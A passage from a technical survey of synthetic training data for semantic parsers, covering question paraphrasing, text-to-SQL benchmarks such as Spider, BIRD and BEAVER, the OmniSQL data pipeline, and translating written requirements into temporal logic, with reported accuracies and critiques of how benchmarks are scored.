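On SCHOLAR, keeping 8,000 groups per depth instead of 2,000 raised coverage slightly but lowered accuracy to 75.5%. Around a third of the canonical examples express something nobody would ask for, such as "Mountain whose elevation is the length of Colorado River". The paraphraser correctly reworded only about 30% of these, compared with 70% of the likely examples, so the unlikely ones also introduce wrong labels.

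The parser still got 50.2% of the uncovered questions right on SCHOLAR and 37.6% on GeoQuery, far more than Herzig and Berant's parser. Yin and colleagues suggest the reason is the variety of their training data, which had about 1,900 and 1,700 program templates, compared with only 125 and 187 in the real questions. That would fit Moisio and colleagues' finding about varied noun phrases, but the two parsers also used different pretrained models and were tested on different sets of uncovered questions.

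Whoever writes the system's rules for idioms has to know how users talk. Yin and colleagues concede that this takes a user study or a sample of real questions.

### Translating the question instead

Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, kept the stilted "canonical" training sentences and changed the user's question, a step they call *projection*. Their system averages the question's word vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, into one vector and finds the canonical sentence with the most similar vector. It then gives that sentence to a parser trained only on canonical sentences. Ideally, "show me the meeting starting latest in the day" becomes "meeting that has the largest start time", which the parser can handle.

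The table gives average accuracy over the seven original OVERNIGHT domains and recipes, an eighth domain that Wang and colleagues added. "Real" means crowd workers' wording, and only an exact match with the correct program counts as correct, so the scores are not comparable with the 59% above.

| Training data | Plain network | Network with BERT vectors | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 19% | 35% | 37% |
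| Real | 27% | 42% | – |
| Both | 25% | 39% | – |

In three domains, projection matched or beat the parsers trained on real wording. But most of its gain over the plain network seems to come from BERT, because feeding BERT's vectors straight into the parser worked almost as well on average and better in two domains. Adding synthetic data to real data lowered both averages, but this is weak evidence against mixing them because the results vary so much. In the basketball domain, the plain network fell from 45% to 1%, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the data.

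OVERNIGHT also suits projection, because every test question began as a canonical sentence and so should have a good match. Nearly half of the free-form calendar questions had no good match, and for those projection can only return a sentence with a different meaning.

Sentences with different meanings can also have similar vectors. Swapping the two colours in "Go through the yellow door and pick up the red ball" changes the meaning but keeps the same words, and Marzoev and colleagues found that BERT's averages do not always separate such pairs. They added a term that compares the sentences noun phrase by noun phrase, which raised the success rate from 59% to 63% on instructions for an agent in a simulated grid of rooms. With too much weight on the term, the system can choose "put the red ball next to the yellow door", which has the right objects but the wrong action.

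### Choosing synthetic examples for variety

Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, studied how to choose training examples from the millions a grammar can produce. They had 5.8 million synthetic questions to a virtual assistant about hotels, books and four other subjects, and 1,619 real questions with their programs. They trained BART on a sample of the synthetic questions and then on the real ones.

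Their templates are coarse. "Hotels with pets allowed" and "books with ebook format" share one, because both filter a table by the value of a property. The synthetic data has 251 templates, and some are vastly more common than others. The sampling method evens them out. It first draws a template T and then draws one of its examples at random, so that each example has the probability

q = p(T)^α / Σ p(T′)^α × 1/c(T),

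where p(T) is the template's share of the synthetic data, c(T) is its number of examples, and the sum runs over all templates. With α = 1, every example is equally likely. With α = 0, every template is. Suppose there are only two templates, with shares of 99% and 1%. The rare one makes up 1% of the sample at α = 1, about 9% at α = 0.5 and half at α = 0, as long as its examples last.

The main test used 20 templates that occur in neither the real nor the synthetic training data, so the synthetic examples could not simply supply the missing structures, as they do in CSL. Scores are percentages of exactly correct programs:

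| Synthetic examples | New templates | Questions like the real training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 81.2 |
| 5,000 at random | 22.2 | 78.9 |
| 1 million at random | 37.7 | 85.0 |
| 5,000 spread over templates | 41.4 | 83.4 |

Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 120,000 with the same method added less than two points, possibly because the rare templates run out and the common ones dominate again. Oren and colleagues also tried a finer method that picks examples one by one to maximise the variety of program fragments. It needed 120,000 examples to reach 40.2%.

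In a small sample of errors, none of those made by the parser trained on 5,000 diverse examples were structural, compared with 30% of those made by the parser trained on 5,000 random examples. Almost all the remaining errors were in details, such as a wrong name or a missing sorting step.

Developers can also learn the distribution of programs from existing data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Data for Semantic Parsing*, counted how often each rule of the database language SQL occurs in the training queries, sampled new queries at those rates and had BART write a question for each. On GeoQuery questions whose queries did not occur in training, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 62.1%. Accuracy reached only 54.8% when they gave all the rules equal probability. Some of the gain comes from the sampled queries including about 15% of the test queries.

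### New structure and natural wording together

Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, asked whether one parser can handle both. They split GeoQuery's real questions into training and test sets in several ways. One split puts the longer questions in the test set. Another makes the combinations of program symbols in the test set as different as possible from those in training, while every symbol still occurs at least once in training.

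Their parser combines two systems. One infers a grammar from the training pairs. It starts with one rule for every example and keeps replacing rules with more general ones as long as this shortens the total description of the grammar and the data. One rule it found turns "X have Y running through them" into a program that intersects X with the places Y traverses. The other system is a fine-tuned T5, which handles questions the grammar cannot parse.

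| System | Standard test | Longer questions | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 92.9% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| Inferred grammar | 76.8% | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Both combined | 92.9% | 52.2% | 56.6% |

The grammar could parse only about 44% of the questions in the two harder tests, one with longer questions and one with new combinations. It got 86% of those right in the first test and 94% in the second. The scores imply that T5 got only about 27% of the remaining questions right. A T5 about 14 times larger, with 3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on both tests. The grammar could parse almost nothing on SQL, whose clauses correspond poorly to the phrases of a question.

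Shaw and colleagues also found that success on synthetic tests was a poor predictor of success on questions written by people. On longer commands in SCAN, an artificial language of phrases like "jump twice", a specialised network called CGPS scored 20.3%, compared with 14.4% for T5. On longer questions from GeoQuery, which were written by people, CGPS scored only 9.3%, compared with 39.1% for T5.

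### When a large language model writes the questions

These experiments all date from 2021 or earlier and used models with at most 3 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about current parsers. Researchers still use the GeoQuery divisions to test large models that parse from examples in the prompt, as in *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances* (2025). Large models can also take over the paraphrasing, but this has not removed the language gap.

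*STILTS-NLI* (2026), a language interface to a set of astronomy commands, asked several large models for thousands of training examples. Some models wrote a script that generated examples by cycling through the command options, so the wording was as stilted as that of a template grammar. Asking Google's NotebookLM for 100 examples at a time produced more natural wording.

Most of the evidence on the models' wording comes from tasks other than parsing. On one measure of diversity in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human text scored 89.2 and synthetic text 79.6, and the size of the model that wrote the synthetic text made no significant difference. *Domain Regeneration* (2025) also reports less variety in the sentence structure of synthetic text. According to *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), model-written questions tend to be specific and technical, while real users'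 questions are often general or vague. *ABISS* (2026) points out that even OmniSQL, which generates SQL training data in deliberately varied styles, produces only well-formed questions.

More varied training data helps only if the variety resembles that of real data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025), models trained on synthetic data did worse than those trained on real data, even when the synthetic data was more diverse. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested how well models detect what users want in real messages to chatbots. Training on a range of styles improved accuracy, but training on a single style lowered it, even though that style resembled the way people write to chatbots.

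Checking that each question matches its query also helps. *Q-NL Verifier* (2025) used GPT-4o to write questions for existing database queries, then trained the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 500 of the pairs. Removing pairs that a separate model judged mismatched raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy further, to 89%.

The logical gap is easier to close once an application has users. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) sampled about 46,000 automated workflows that people had built and used GPT-4 to write a request for each. The programs come from real use instead of a grammar with a depth limit, but the requests are still in GPT-4's wording.

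## Database questions: from tidy benchmarks to company data warehouses

Most of the parsers described so far learned to query one small database. Companies want systems that work on databases with hundreds of tables. In *text-to-SQL*, a model receives a question and a database's *schema* (the names of its tables and columns) and writes a query in SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give a simple example. For the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?", the correct query is

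`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;`

which counts the rows of the table Orders that have 2023 in the year column.

Most benchmarks report *execution accuracy*, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a reference (*gold*) query. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two different queries can return the same result by coincidence. If every order in the test database dates from 2023, a query meant to count the orders from 2023 returns the right number even if it omits the condition on the year.

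Questions inside an organisation can need much longer queries. Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *BEAVER*, built a benchmark from three private data warehouses, which are large databases that combine an organisation's records, and have since expanded it. One question concerns the ten departments with the most subject units in a university's humanities school, and rooms in the Stata building. The gold query has more than 100 lines, three levels of nesting and six *joins* (a join combines two tables by matching values). In outline, it does the following:

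1. It calculates the range, variance and standard deviation of subject units for each department.
2. It lists the rooms in the Stata building with an area above 400 and the courses that meet there.
3. It combines the two lists and ranks the departments to find the top ten.

Steps 1 and 2 are *common table expressions* (CTEs), named intermediate results that the rest of the query can use.

Much of the difficulty is in finding the data. The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number and does not contain the word "Stata", so a model has to search another table to learn that the "Ray and Maria Stata Center" is building 32. It also has to work out that FCLT_ROOM_KEY in the table of rooms matches MEET_PLACE in a table of courses, because the schema does not record this link.

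### How the benchmarks differ in structure

Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 larger databases with more realistic contents. Spider 2.0 takes its tasks from professional data work, and most researchers use a version with 547 questions. Chen and colleagues compared the averages:

| Benchmark | Tables per database | Columns per database | Tokens per query | Joins per query | Levels of nesting | CTEs per query |
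|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 5.1 | 25.7 | 22.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| BIRD | 6.8 | 72.5 | 37.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Spider 2.0 | 52.6 | 803.6 | 144.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| BEAVER | 101.5 | 869.4 | 316.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

A query with nothing nested inside it counts as one level, so most Spider and BIRD queries have no nesting. Fine-tuning on these two datasets gives a model very few examples of the structures common in the other two.

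The averages exaggerate the contrast in places. *Argo-Bench* (2026) examined Spider 2.0-Snow, the version that runs entirely on the cloud database Snowflake, and found that many of its tables are shards, which are pieces of a larger table that all have the same columns. If each sharded table is counted once, 75% of the 276 questions with a public gold query need at most two tables.

BEAVER's averages come mostly from synthetic queries, as only 254 of its 9,128 queries were taken directly from the organisations' logs and reports. *BenchPress* (Wenz, Bouattour and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier release, queries to the university's warehouse averaged about 100 tokens and two levels of nesting. Those queries were roughly three times as long as BIRD's, while queries in the current release are more than eight times as long as BIRD's.

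### Generating 2.5 million training examples

Company databases and query logs are usually confidential, so developers have little real data to train on. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSQL*, had openly available language models generate 2,544,390 training examples in four steps:

1. **Databases.** A model receives a table from the web, imagines a business that might use it and designs a database of about ten tables. In a second pass, it adds columns and missing links between tables. This produced 16,583 databases.
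2. **Queries.** A model writes 300 queries for each database. The prompt specifies one of four levels, from "simple" to "highly complex", and includes a definition and an example of that level. A program removes queries that fail to run and keeps only one query for each pattern.
3. **Questions.** A model translates each query into English in one of nine styles, such as formal, colloquial or vague. It writes several versions, and the program keeps the one most similar to the others.
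4. **Worked solutions.** A model writes several step-by-step derivations of the query from the question. The program runs the resulting queries and picks a solution from the largest group that agrees.

Generating a question from a query is safer than the reverse, because describing a query is easier than writing one. The original query from step 2 can still contain mistakes, such as an unnecessary column, and Li and colleagues found that the query at the end of the worked solution often fits the question better.

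The nine styles only partly address the language gap. A "vague" question asks for "older students", with a note defining these as students aged 18 or over. The model therefore learns to apply a definition it is given, but a real user may not supply one.

The structural gap also remains wide. The synthetic databases average 10 tables and 74 columns, close to BIRD's averages and about a tenth of BEAVER's. By Li and colleagues' count, the synthetic queries are 2.3 times as long as BIRD's and have 1.75 joins on average. About 40% contain CTEs, which BIRD's queries almost never use.

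### How much the synthetic data helped

Li and colleagues used this data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models for programming, in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also included the training sets of Spider and BIRD, so a comparison with the base model alone doesn't show what the synthetic data contributed. For the 7B model, they trained two further versions without it. The table shows execution accuracy in percent:

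| Training data | Spider test | BIRD | Spider 2.0, SQLite part | EHRSQL | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.2 | 50.9 | 1.5 | 24.3 | 67.5 |
| Spider and BIRD | 80.7 | 55.1 | 3.0 | 31.4 | 65.8 |
| Spider and BIRD with worked solutions | 86.6 | 59.6 | 5.9 | 26.0 | 72.0 |
| The same plus the synthetic data | 87.9 | 63.9 | 10.4 | 34.9 | 76.1 |

SQLite is a simple database system, and EHRSQL has questions about hospital records. Spider-DK has questions that depend on unstated common knowledge.

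The synthetic data accounts for 1.3 of the 5.7 points gained over the base model on the Spider test set, 4.3 of the 13 on BIRD and 8.9 of the 10.6 on EHRSQL. It therefore helped most on EHRSQL, whose subject the human-written training sets don't cover. On the SQLite part of Spider 2.0, the score rose from 1.5% to 10.4%, but that part has only 135 questions. The base model answered two of them correctly and the final model 14, and the synthetic data accounts for six of the extra twelve.

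Most of the other 121 failures are probably due more to the difficulty of the questions than to the training data. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored only 14.8% when Li and colleagues gave it the same task without fine-tuning. The best achievable score is hard to measure here because XLANG Lab asks developers, on its *Spider 2.0* website, not to fine-tune on the published gold queries.

The second row of the table shows that training on small, clean datasets can make a model slightly worse. After training on the plain question-query pairs of Spider and BIRD, the base model scored slightly lower on Spider's own test set and on Spider-DK. Li and colleagues suspect that some openly available models had already been trained on Spider and BIRD, which would leave little to gain. Training with worked solutions raised four of the five scores, and they attribute this partly to the correction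 of wrong labels in the two datasets.

Su and colleagues fine-tuned two 8B models on Spider and found that worked solutions help most with difficult queries, at least for some models. With worked solutions, Qwen3 improved from 70.2% to 81.1% on hard questions and from 71.6% to 79.3% on extra-hard ones, but lost 1.7 points on easy ones. Llama 3.1 gained 5.5 points on extra-hard questions and lost 1.2 on hard ones, and its overall score did not change.

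Larger models gained less from OmniSQL's data. Averaged over nine tests, fine-tuning added 8.4 points at 7B, 2.9 at 14B and 2.4 at 32B. On Spider-DK, the 7B model improved by 8.6 points, but the 14B model fell from 73.6% to 72.9% and the 32B model from 78.3% to 76.1%. A developer who tried the recipe only on a small model would have missed these declines. They amount to about 4 and 12 questions out of 535, but both fine-tuned models also scored below their base models when Li and colleagues sampled eight answers and took a majority vote. Li and colleagues think the larger base models already had more general knowledge, and suggest adding synthetic questions that require common sense.

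Comparisons between fine-tuned and prompted models need care. Su and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, prompted with three examples, scored 51.5% on the Spider test set, far below their fine-tuned 8B models. Li and colleagues report 85.5% for DeepSeek-V3 on the same 2,147 questions. The 34-point difference must come mainly from the prompt or from how the researchers extracted and scored the answers, so the lower figure is poor evidence for the benefits of fine-tuning.

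### Why company warehouses are harder

Chen and colleagues tested seven language models with four methods on BEAVER. The best method was ReFoRCE, an agent that explores columns by running small queries, writes several candidate queries and chooses among them by vote. It reached 11.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 10.8% with GPT-5.2.

These are general models working from prompts, and nobody had fine-tuned them on simple SQL examples for the test. Their scores therefore show how hard the inputs are, but provide little evidence about the harm done by narrow training. Results from two of the other methods, DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL, suggest that simple examples may hurt performance. Their prompts contain fixed examples designed for benchmarks like Spider and BIRD, and they averaged 5.1% and 3.6%, compared with 7.6% for ordinary prompting with a few examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores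 to the simple examples, though the methods also differ in other ways.

To locate the failures, they divided the task into five subtasks and had people write the correct answers to each. The scores below are for ReFoRCE, averaged over the seven models:

| Subtask | In the Stata question | Score without help | Score with all five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tables | Five tables out of 97 | 70.1 | 91.9 |
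| Find the join keys | Room key matches meeting place | 35.5 | 75.7 |
| Match phrases to columns | "Rooms" means FCLT_ROOM_KEY | 61.6 | 83.4 |
| Apply domain knowledge | The Stata building is number 32 | 20.4 | 27.1 |
| Divide the question | Departments first, then rooms | 50.8 | 64.8 |

The first four scores are F1 scores, which fall when a query leaves out something it needs or includes something it doesn't. For the last subtask, another language model graded the query against the human-written parts.

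Joins are difficult because the warehouses rarely declare them. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) found 127 declared joins in an earlier, smaller release of BEAVER, and their system inferred another 1,113. For a company's own warehouse, they propose learning the joins from past queries, which show how people combine the tables.

When GPT-5.2 received the answers to all five subtasks, its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 30.1%. Finding the right data is therefore a large part of the problem, but about 70% of the queries were still wrong, partly because every part of a long query has to be right. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each part right 80% of the time would get only 33% (0.8⁵) of five-part queries entirely right.

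Chen and colleagues examined 275 of the queries that were wrong despite this help. In 46.8%, the main error was in the structure or the calculation, such as grouping rows at the wrong level or counting courses instead of adding up enrolments. Another 35.2% used the wrong tables, columns or joins, even though the prompt had listed the right ones. The remaining 18% had missing or wrong conditions. For example, a query about privately owned academic buildings returned every building.

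Writing the query in smaller steps may reduce the structural errors. In *Reward-SQL*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to write a series of CTEs and run each one before continuing. In one example, the task was to find the players with the most runs per match. A model that wrote the whole query at once joined an unnecessary table, which duplicated rows and inflated the totals. Running each step can reveal the duplicates. Their system got 70.3% on BIRD, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only on whether the final result was right, and made 82.4% fewer grouping errors. That is a large improvement on the kind of error most common in BEAVER, but BIRD's queries are about an eighth as long.

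### Building long queries from pieces of real ones

The organisations behind BEAVER could share only one month of logs and reports. Chen and colleagues expanded the resulting 254 queries with a method they call *Structural Template Recomposition*:

1. They search the real queries for recurring patterns and remove all names and values, which leaves 594 templates. Some describe a plain query. Others describe a way to nest one query inside another, a way to combine several queries through CTEs, or a condition that requires local knowledge.
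2. GPT-5.2 fills in a plain template with tables and columns drawn at random from the warehouse, provided the tables have a valid join.
3. Experts check the query and run it to make sure that it returns something.
4. GPT-5.2 places the checked query inside a nesting template or combines several of them through a CTE template. The experts check the result, which can then go through one more round.

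OmniSQL prompts a model for a "highly complex" query and leaves the meaning of that phrase open. In recomposition, the structure comes from queries that people in the organisation actually ran, and the model only fills it in and connects the pieces. The need for local knowledge can also vary independently of complexity. ReFoRCE averaged 32.0% on simple queries that need local knowledge, 7.2% on complex queries that don't, and 5.4% on complex queries that do. Complexity therefore reduces performance more than the need for local knowledge does, although complex queries also involve more tables and columns that a system can get wrong.

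The method shares two weaknesses with the grammars of the previous section. Because it chooses columns at random, it can combine realistic pieces into questions that nobody would ask. The depth of its queries is also limited, because GPT-5.2 had trouble writing correct ones beyond two rounds of combination. Unlike a grammar, the method also needs experts to check every query. Still, ReFoRCE scored about the same on the synthetic queries (9.5%) as on the real ones (8.2%), and the four methods ranked in the same order on both.

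So far, Chen and colleagues have used these queries only for testing. They have published 7,978 of the 9,128 queries and keep the rest private, so other researchers could fine-tune a model on the public queries and use the private ones to estimate the best achievable score. This would show how much of the failure comes from a lack of suitable training data.

### Recent scores and faulty answer keys

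Scores on Spider 2.0 have risen quickly since its release, when the best model solved 17.1% of the tasks. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the top two systems had reached 96.7% and 96.5% by May 2026, according to *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026). The leaders are agents that use large models. CodeS, a fine-tuned model with 15 billion parameters, scored 0% on an earlier leaderboard. DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4o without fine-tuning it, also scored 0%, so fine-tuning alone can't explain the failure.

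Models have not made the same progress on BEAVER. In November 2026, *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still listed 10.8%, achieved with GPT-5.2, as the best result for agents on the current release. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones would probably do better.

High scores on Spider 2.0 may not carry over to other company data. Chen and colleagues note that ReFoRCE scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0 but 11.4% on BEAVER. A weaker model is unlikely to explain the drop, because the Spider 2.0 score came from OpenAI's o3 and the BEAVER score from the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* reports that three systems with 63–73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored only 27–37% on DevRev, another company benchmark, which measures accuracy differently. One possible reason for these gaps is that XLANG Lab has published the correct results for every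 Spider 2.0 question, so developers can adjust their systems to it.

Errors in the answer keys make all these scores less certain. Spider 2.0 originally had one gold query per question. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), as more teams submitted answers, the benchmark's maintainers found that many questions have several valid queries with different correct results, and they have kept updating the scoring. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from fairer marking. Outsiders can check only part of the key. *HybridResearcher* (2026) counts gold queries for just 24 of the 135 SQLite questions, and the others have only a stored result.

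BEAVER has a similar problem. Wenz and colleagues say that several queries can often answer the same question in the university's warehouse, because it contains overlapping tables and stored copies of earlier results. Akgül and colleagues classified 95 of 209 questions from the earlier release as open-ended. For example, a question about "sales trends" could mean weekly or monthly figures. On the open-ended questions, a language model grading queries out of ten gave their system an average of 9.00 and the gold queries 8.85. But when it compared the two directly, it rated the gold query better for 61% of these questions and the system's for 28%.

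Annotators for the current release of BEAVER had to write questions that have only one possible result and state every condition in the query. This makes scoring fairer, but the questions are more explicit than most users' would be, so BEAVER tests models on structure and unfamiliar schemas more than on vague wording.

Faulty marking is unlikely to account for most of the failures on BEAVER. Even if a quarter of all the questions had been answered correctly but marked wrong, GPT-5.2's true accuracy would be about 36%. GPT-5.2 also got only 30.1% right when it was given the answers to the five subtasks. Those answers come from the gold query and show which tables, columns and conditions the annotators had in mind, which should settle most disagreements about what a question means.

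## Translating written requirements into temporal logic

To verify a controller, engineers write its requirements as formulas, and a *model checker* then searches for any behaviour of the controller that breaks them. A mistranslated safety requirement can go unnoticed, whereas a wrong database query returns a result that someone can inspect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a model checker with the wrong formula can report no violations for an unsafe plan.

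*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a standard notation for such formulas. It treats the behaviour of a system as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, every *proposition* (a basic statement such as "the light is red") is either true or false. LTL combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time:

- G p (always): p is true now and at every later step.
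- F p (eventually): p is true now or at some later step.
- X p (next): p is true at the next step.
- p U q (until): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, give a typical benchmark sentence: "Once the light is red, it must remain red until it turns yellow." Its formula is

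G(red → (red U yellow)).

The G applies the rule at every step, and the arrow limits it to steps when the light is red. The U requires yellow to come eventually, so a light that stays red forever breaks the rule.

### Two readings of "unless"

Take an invented requirement: "If the alarm sounds, the pump shall run unless the operator presses stop." One reading treats the stop button as an exception:

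G((alarm ∧ ¬stop) → pump)

Whenever the alarm is sounding and nobody is pressing stop, the pump must run. On the other reading, the alarm starts the pump and only the button may end the pumping:

G(alarm → (pump W stop))

W is the "weak until". It works like U, except that stop may never come, in which case the pump has to run forever. Now suppose the alarm sounds only briefly:

| Step | Alarm | Stop button | Pump |
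|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sounding | not pressed | running |
| 2 and all later steps | silent | not pressed | off |

The first formula holds because it requires nothing once the alarm is silent. The second fails because the pump stopped and nobody had pressed the button. A designer worried about burning out the pump might want the first formula, while one worried about flooding might want the second.

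Researchers have treated each of the two readings as correct. One of Ma and colleagues' requirements is that a navigation system average the angles from two modules, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Their aerospace experts wrote the formula with U and counted GPT-4o's exception reading as an error. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) had their system translate Virginia's driving laws, which have no reference formulas, and judged its exception reading correct for phrases like "unless otherwise directed by a law-enforcement officer". A model trained on pairs that follow one convention would make mistakes where the other applies, and more pairs of the same kind would only make it follow that convention more consistently. The aerospace experts' formula is also debatable because it uses U instead of W, so a flight violates it if both modules keep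 working and the GPS signal never returns.

Saha and colleagues also measured how much ambiguous timing affects benchmark scores. "First go to A, then proceed to B" may or may not forbid visiting B before A, and the labels in two benchmarks consistently allow it. The researchers removed the 60 pairs (31%) on which the strict and loose readings differ. On the synthetic benchmark, the score for ordinary prompting with five examples then rose from 76.5% to 97.4%, so most of its apparent errors had come from interpreting ambiguous sentences differently from the labels. The score for AdaRule, a system that derives translation rules from training examples, rose only from 78.9% to 81.6%. Its small lead on the full benchmark seems to have come from learning which reading the labels use.

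### From fixed patterns to fine-tuned models

Early systems matched requirements to a fixed set of patterns. The "response" pattern, for example, requires that every request eventually get an answer, written G(request → F answer). *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) notes that pattern matching guarantees a correct formula for requirements that fit a pattern but cannot express any others.

*NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned T5 on about 28,000 pairs of English descriptions and temporal logic formulas. Roughly 13,000 pairs came from existing datasets on robot navigation and electronic circuits. For the other 15,108, a program assembled random formulas, GPT-3 described them in English and annotators corrected the descriptions. Some of the random formulas made little sense, so in a second version GPT-3 also translated its description back into a formula, which tended to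 replace odd formulas with more natural ones. Annotators could then process 120 pairs an hour, up from 80.

The researchers also replaced every proposition with a placeholder, so that "if a response is created in Slack" becomes "if prop_1". This step, known as *lifting*, concentrates training on logical structure, which is the same in every subject area. The best version correctly translated 97.5% of new GPT-3-assisted sentences and 90.1% of 100 sentences written by volunteers. The drop is small, but the training data partly imitated the volunteers' style, because GPT-3 had used another 100 of their sentences as examples.

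Most of the borrowed training pairs were probably shallow. Ma and colleagues examined a benchmark drawn partly from the same navigation and circuit datasets. Its sentences average 15.3 tokens, and only 9.8% have two or more layers of nesting.

English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, needed far fewer pairs. Their system, GraFT, combines lifting with a T5 model that can write only valid formulas. They trained it on up to 2,000 pairs from three datasets of robot commands, called CW, GLTL and Navi. In a separate experiment, they trained it on two datasets at a time and tested it on all three. The scores are percentages of correct formulas:

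| Test dataset | Main experiment, trained on all three | Trained on this dataset and one other | Trained only on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 99.9 | 58.8 or 70.0 | 63.2 |
| GLTL | 99.8 | 48.3 or 56.2 | 41.1 |
| Navi | 99.1 | 73.0 or 73.1 | 21.2 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence that a model can produce formulas it has not seen before. The three datasets contain about 20,000 sentences but at most 369 distinct formulas, so most of the test formulas probably appeared in training, paired with differently worded sentences. A model can do well on such a test by recognising which familiar formula matches a sentence.

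The middle column is a fairer baseline for the last column than the first column is. Scores in the second experiment were much lower even on datasets that the model had trained on, so comparing the first column with the last would exaggerate the effect of distribution shift. Leaving out Navi lowered the score by about 52 points and leaving out GLTL lowered it by 7 to 15, while leaving out CW made no clear difference. CW has only 39 distinct formulas, and the other two datasets may cover most of their structures.

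Template-based training does not always fail on human wording. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to write signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. They built 28,880 pairs in English and Chinese by filling in formula templates and having a language model write a requirement for each formula. They used 80% of the pairs for training. For an extra test, people wrote about 200 requirements without the templates. The first two columns below are for English, and all scores are percentages:

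| Model | Template-based test, exact match | Sample of the same test, judged by people | Requirements written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL (fine-tuned) | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (prompted) | 26 | 53 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (prompted) | 31 | 50 | 51 |

The fine-tuned model's large lead in the first column disappears when people judge the meaning of the formulas, so the lead came mostly from writing formulas the way the benchmark does. Fine-tuning still made a small model, which had scored 7% on the English test beforehand, as accurate as much larger ones, and it kept up with them on requirements written by people. All three models got nearly half of those requirements wrong. According to Ye and colleagues, ReasonSTL's remaining failures come mainly from unusual names for propositions and ambiguous descriptions of events. For instance, "rises above 50" can mean the moment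 of crossing 50 or the whole time above it.

### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

GraFT's method of preventing invalid formulas is *grammar-constrained decoding*. A language model writes one token at a time and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 32,000 entries in T5. The method adds a filter:

1. A parser keeps track of the formula so far and lists the tokens that may come next. After "G (", a proposition or "¬" may follow, but ")" may not. GraFT's list never has more than 20 tokens.
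2. A program sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
3. The model chooses from the tokens that remain.

GraFT also applies the filter during training, so the model does not have to learn to avoid invalid tokens. But filtering the output cannot change the relative probability of two valid tokens. If their scores are z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(z₁ − z₂) both before and after filtering. Suppose a model gives the operator U a probability of 30%, W 20% and invalid tokens the other 50%. Filtering raises U to 60% and W to 40%, so if W is correct, the wrong operator is still more probable.

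Quansah and Bonnah fine-tuned a T5-type model with 3 billion parameters on about 180,000 pairs of requirements and formulas from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. The formulas are 1 to 22 levels deep, with an average of 5, counting every operator as a level. The model writes stylised English such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", and a fixed program converts it to linear temporal logic. When a grammar constrained the model's output on held-out requirements from the same corpus, 93.7% of the formulas were well-formed but only 27.8% were correct. Without the constraint, these figures fell to 86.8% and 25.3%.

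Their system also tries to repair malformed formulas, contradictions and formulas that are always true. These checks miss most mistakes because 71.6% of the wrong formulas have none of these defects. Only 18.4% of the repaired outputs were correct, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair. In a sample of 100 undetected errors, 41 had an operator in the wrong place, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), and another 28 confused similar operators, such as U and W.

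The training and test requirements came from the same corpus, so distribution shift cannot explain the low score. Possible causes are difficult formulas, the size of the model and unclear requirements. Quansah and Bonnah also list a score of 6.8% for NL2TL on this corpus, but the system they describe prompts GPT-4, so the figure does not measure how well the fine-tuned T5 generalises.

### Requirements from real projects

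Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems, one that finds the Sun and one that manages propulsion. The requirements average 43.7 tokens, and 63.2% have two or more layers of nesting. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, found 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them wrongly, so it got only 49 of the 112 formulas right (43.8%).

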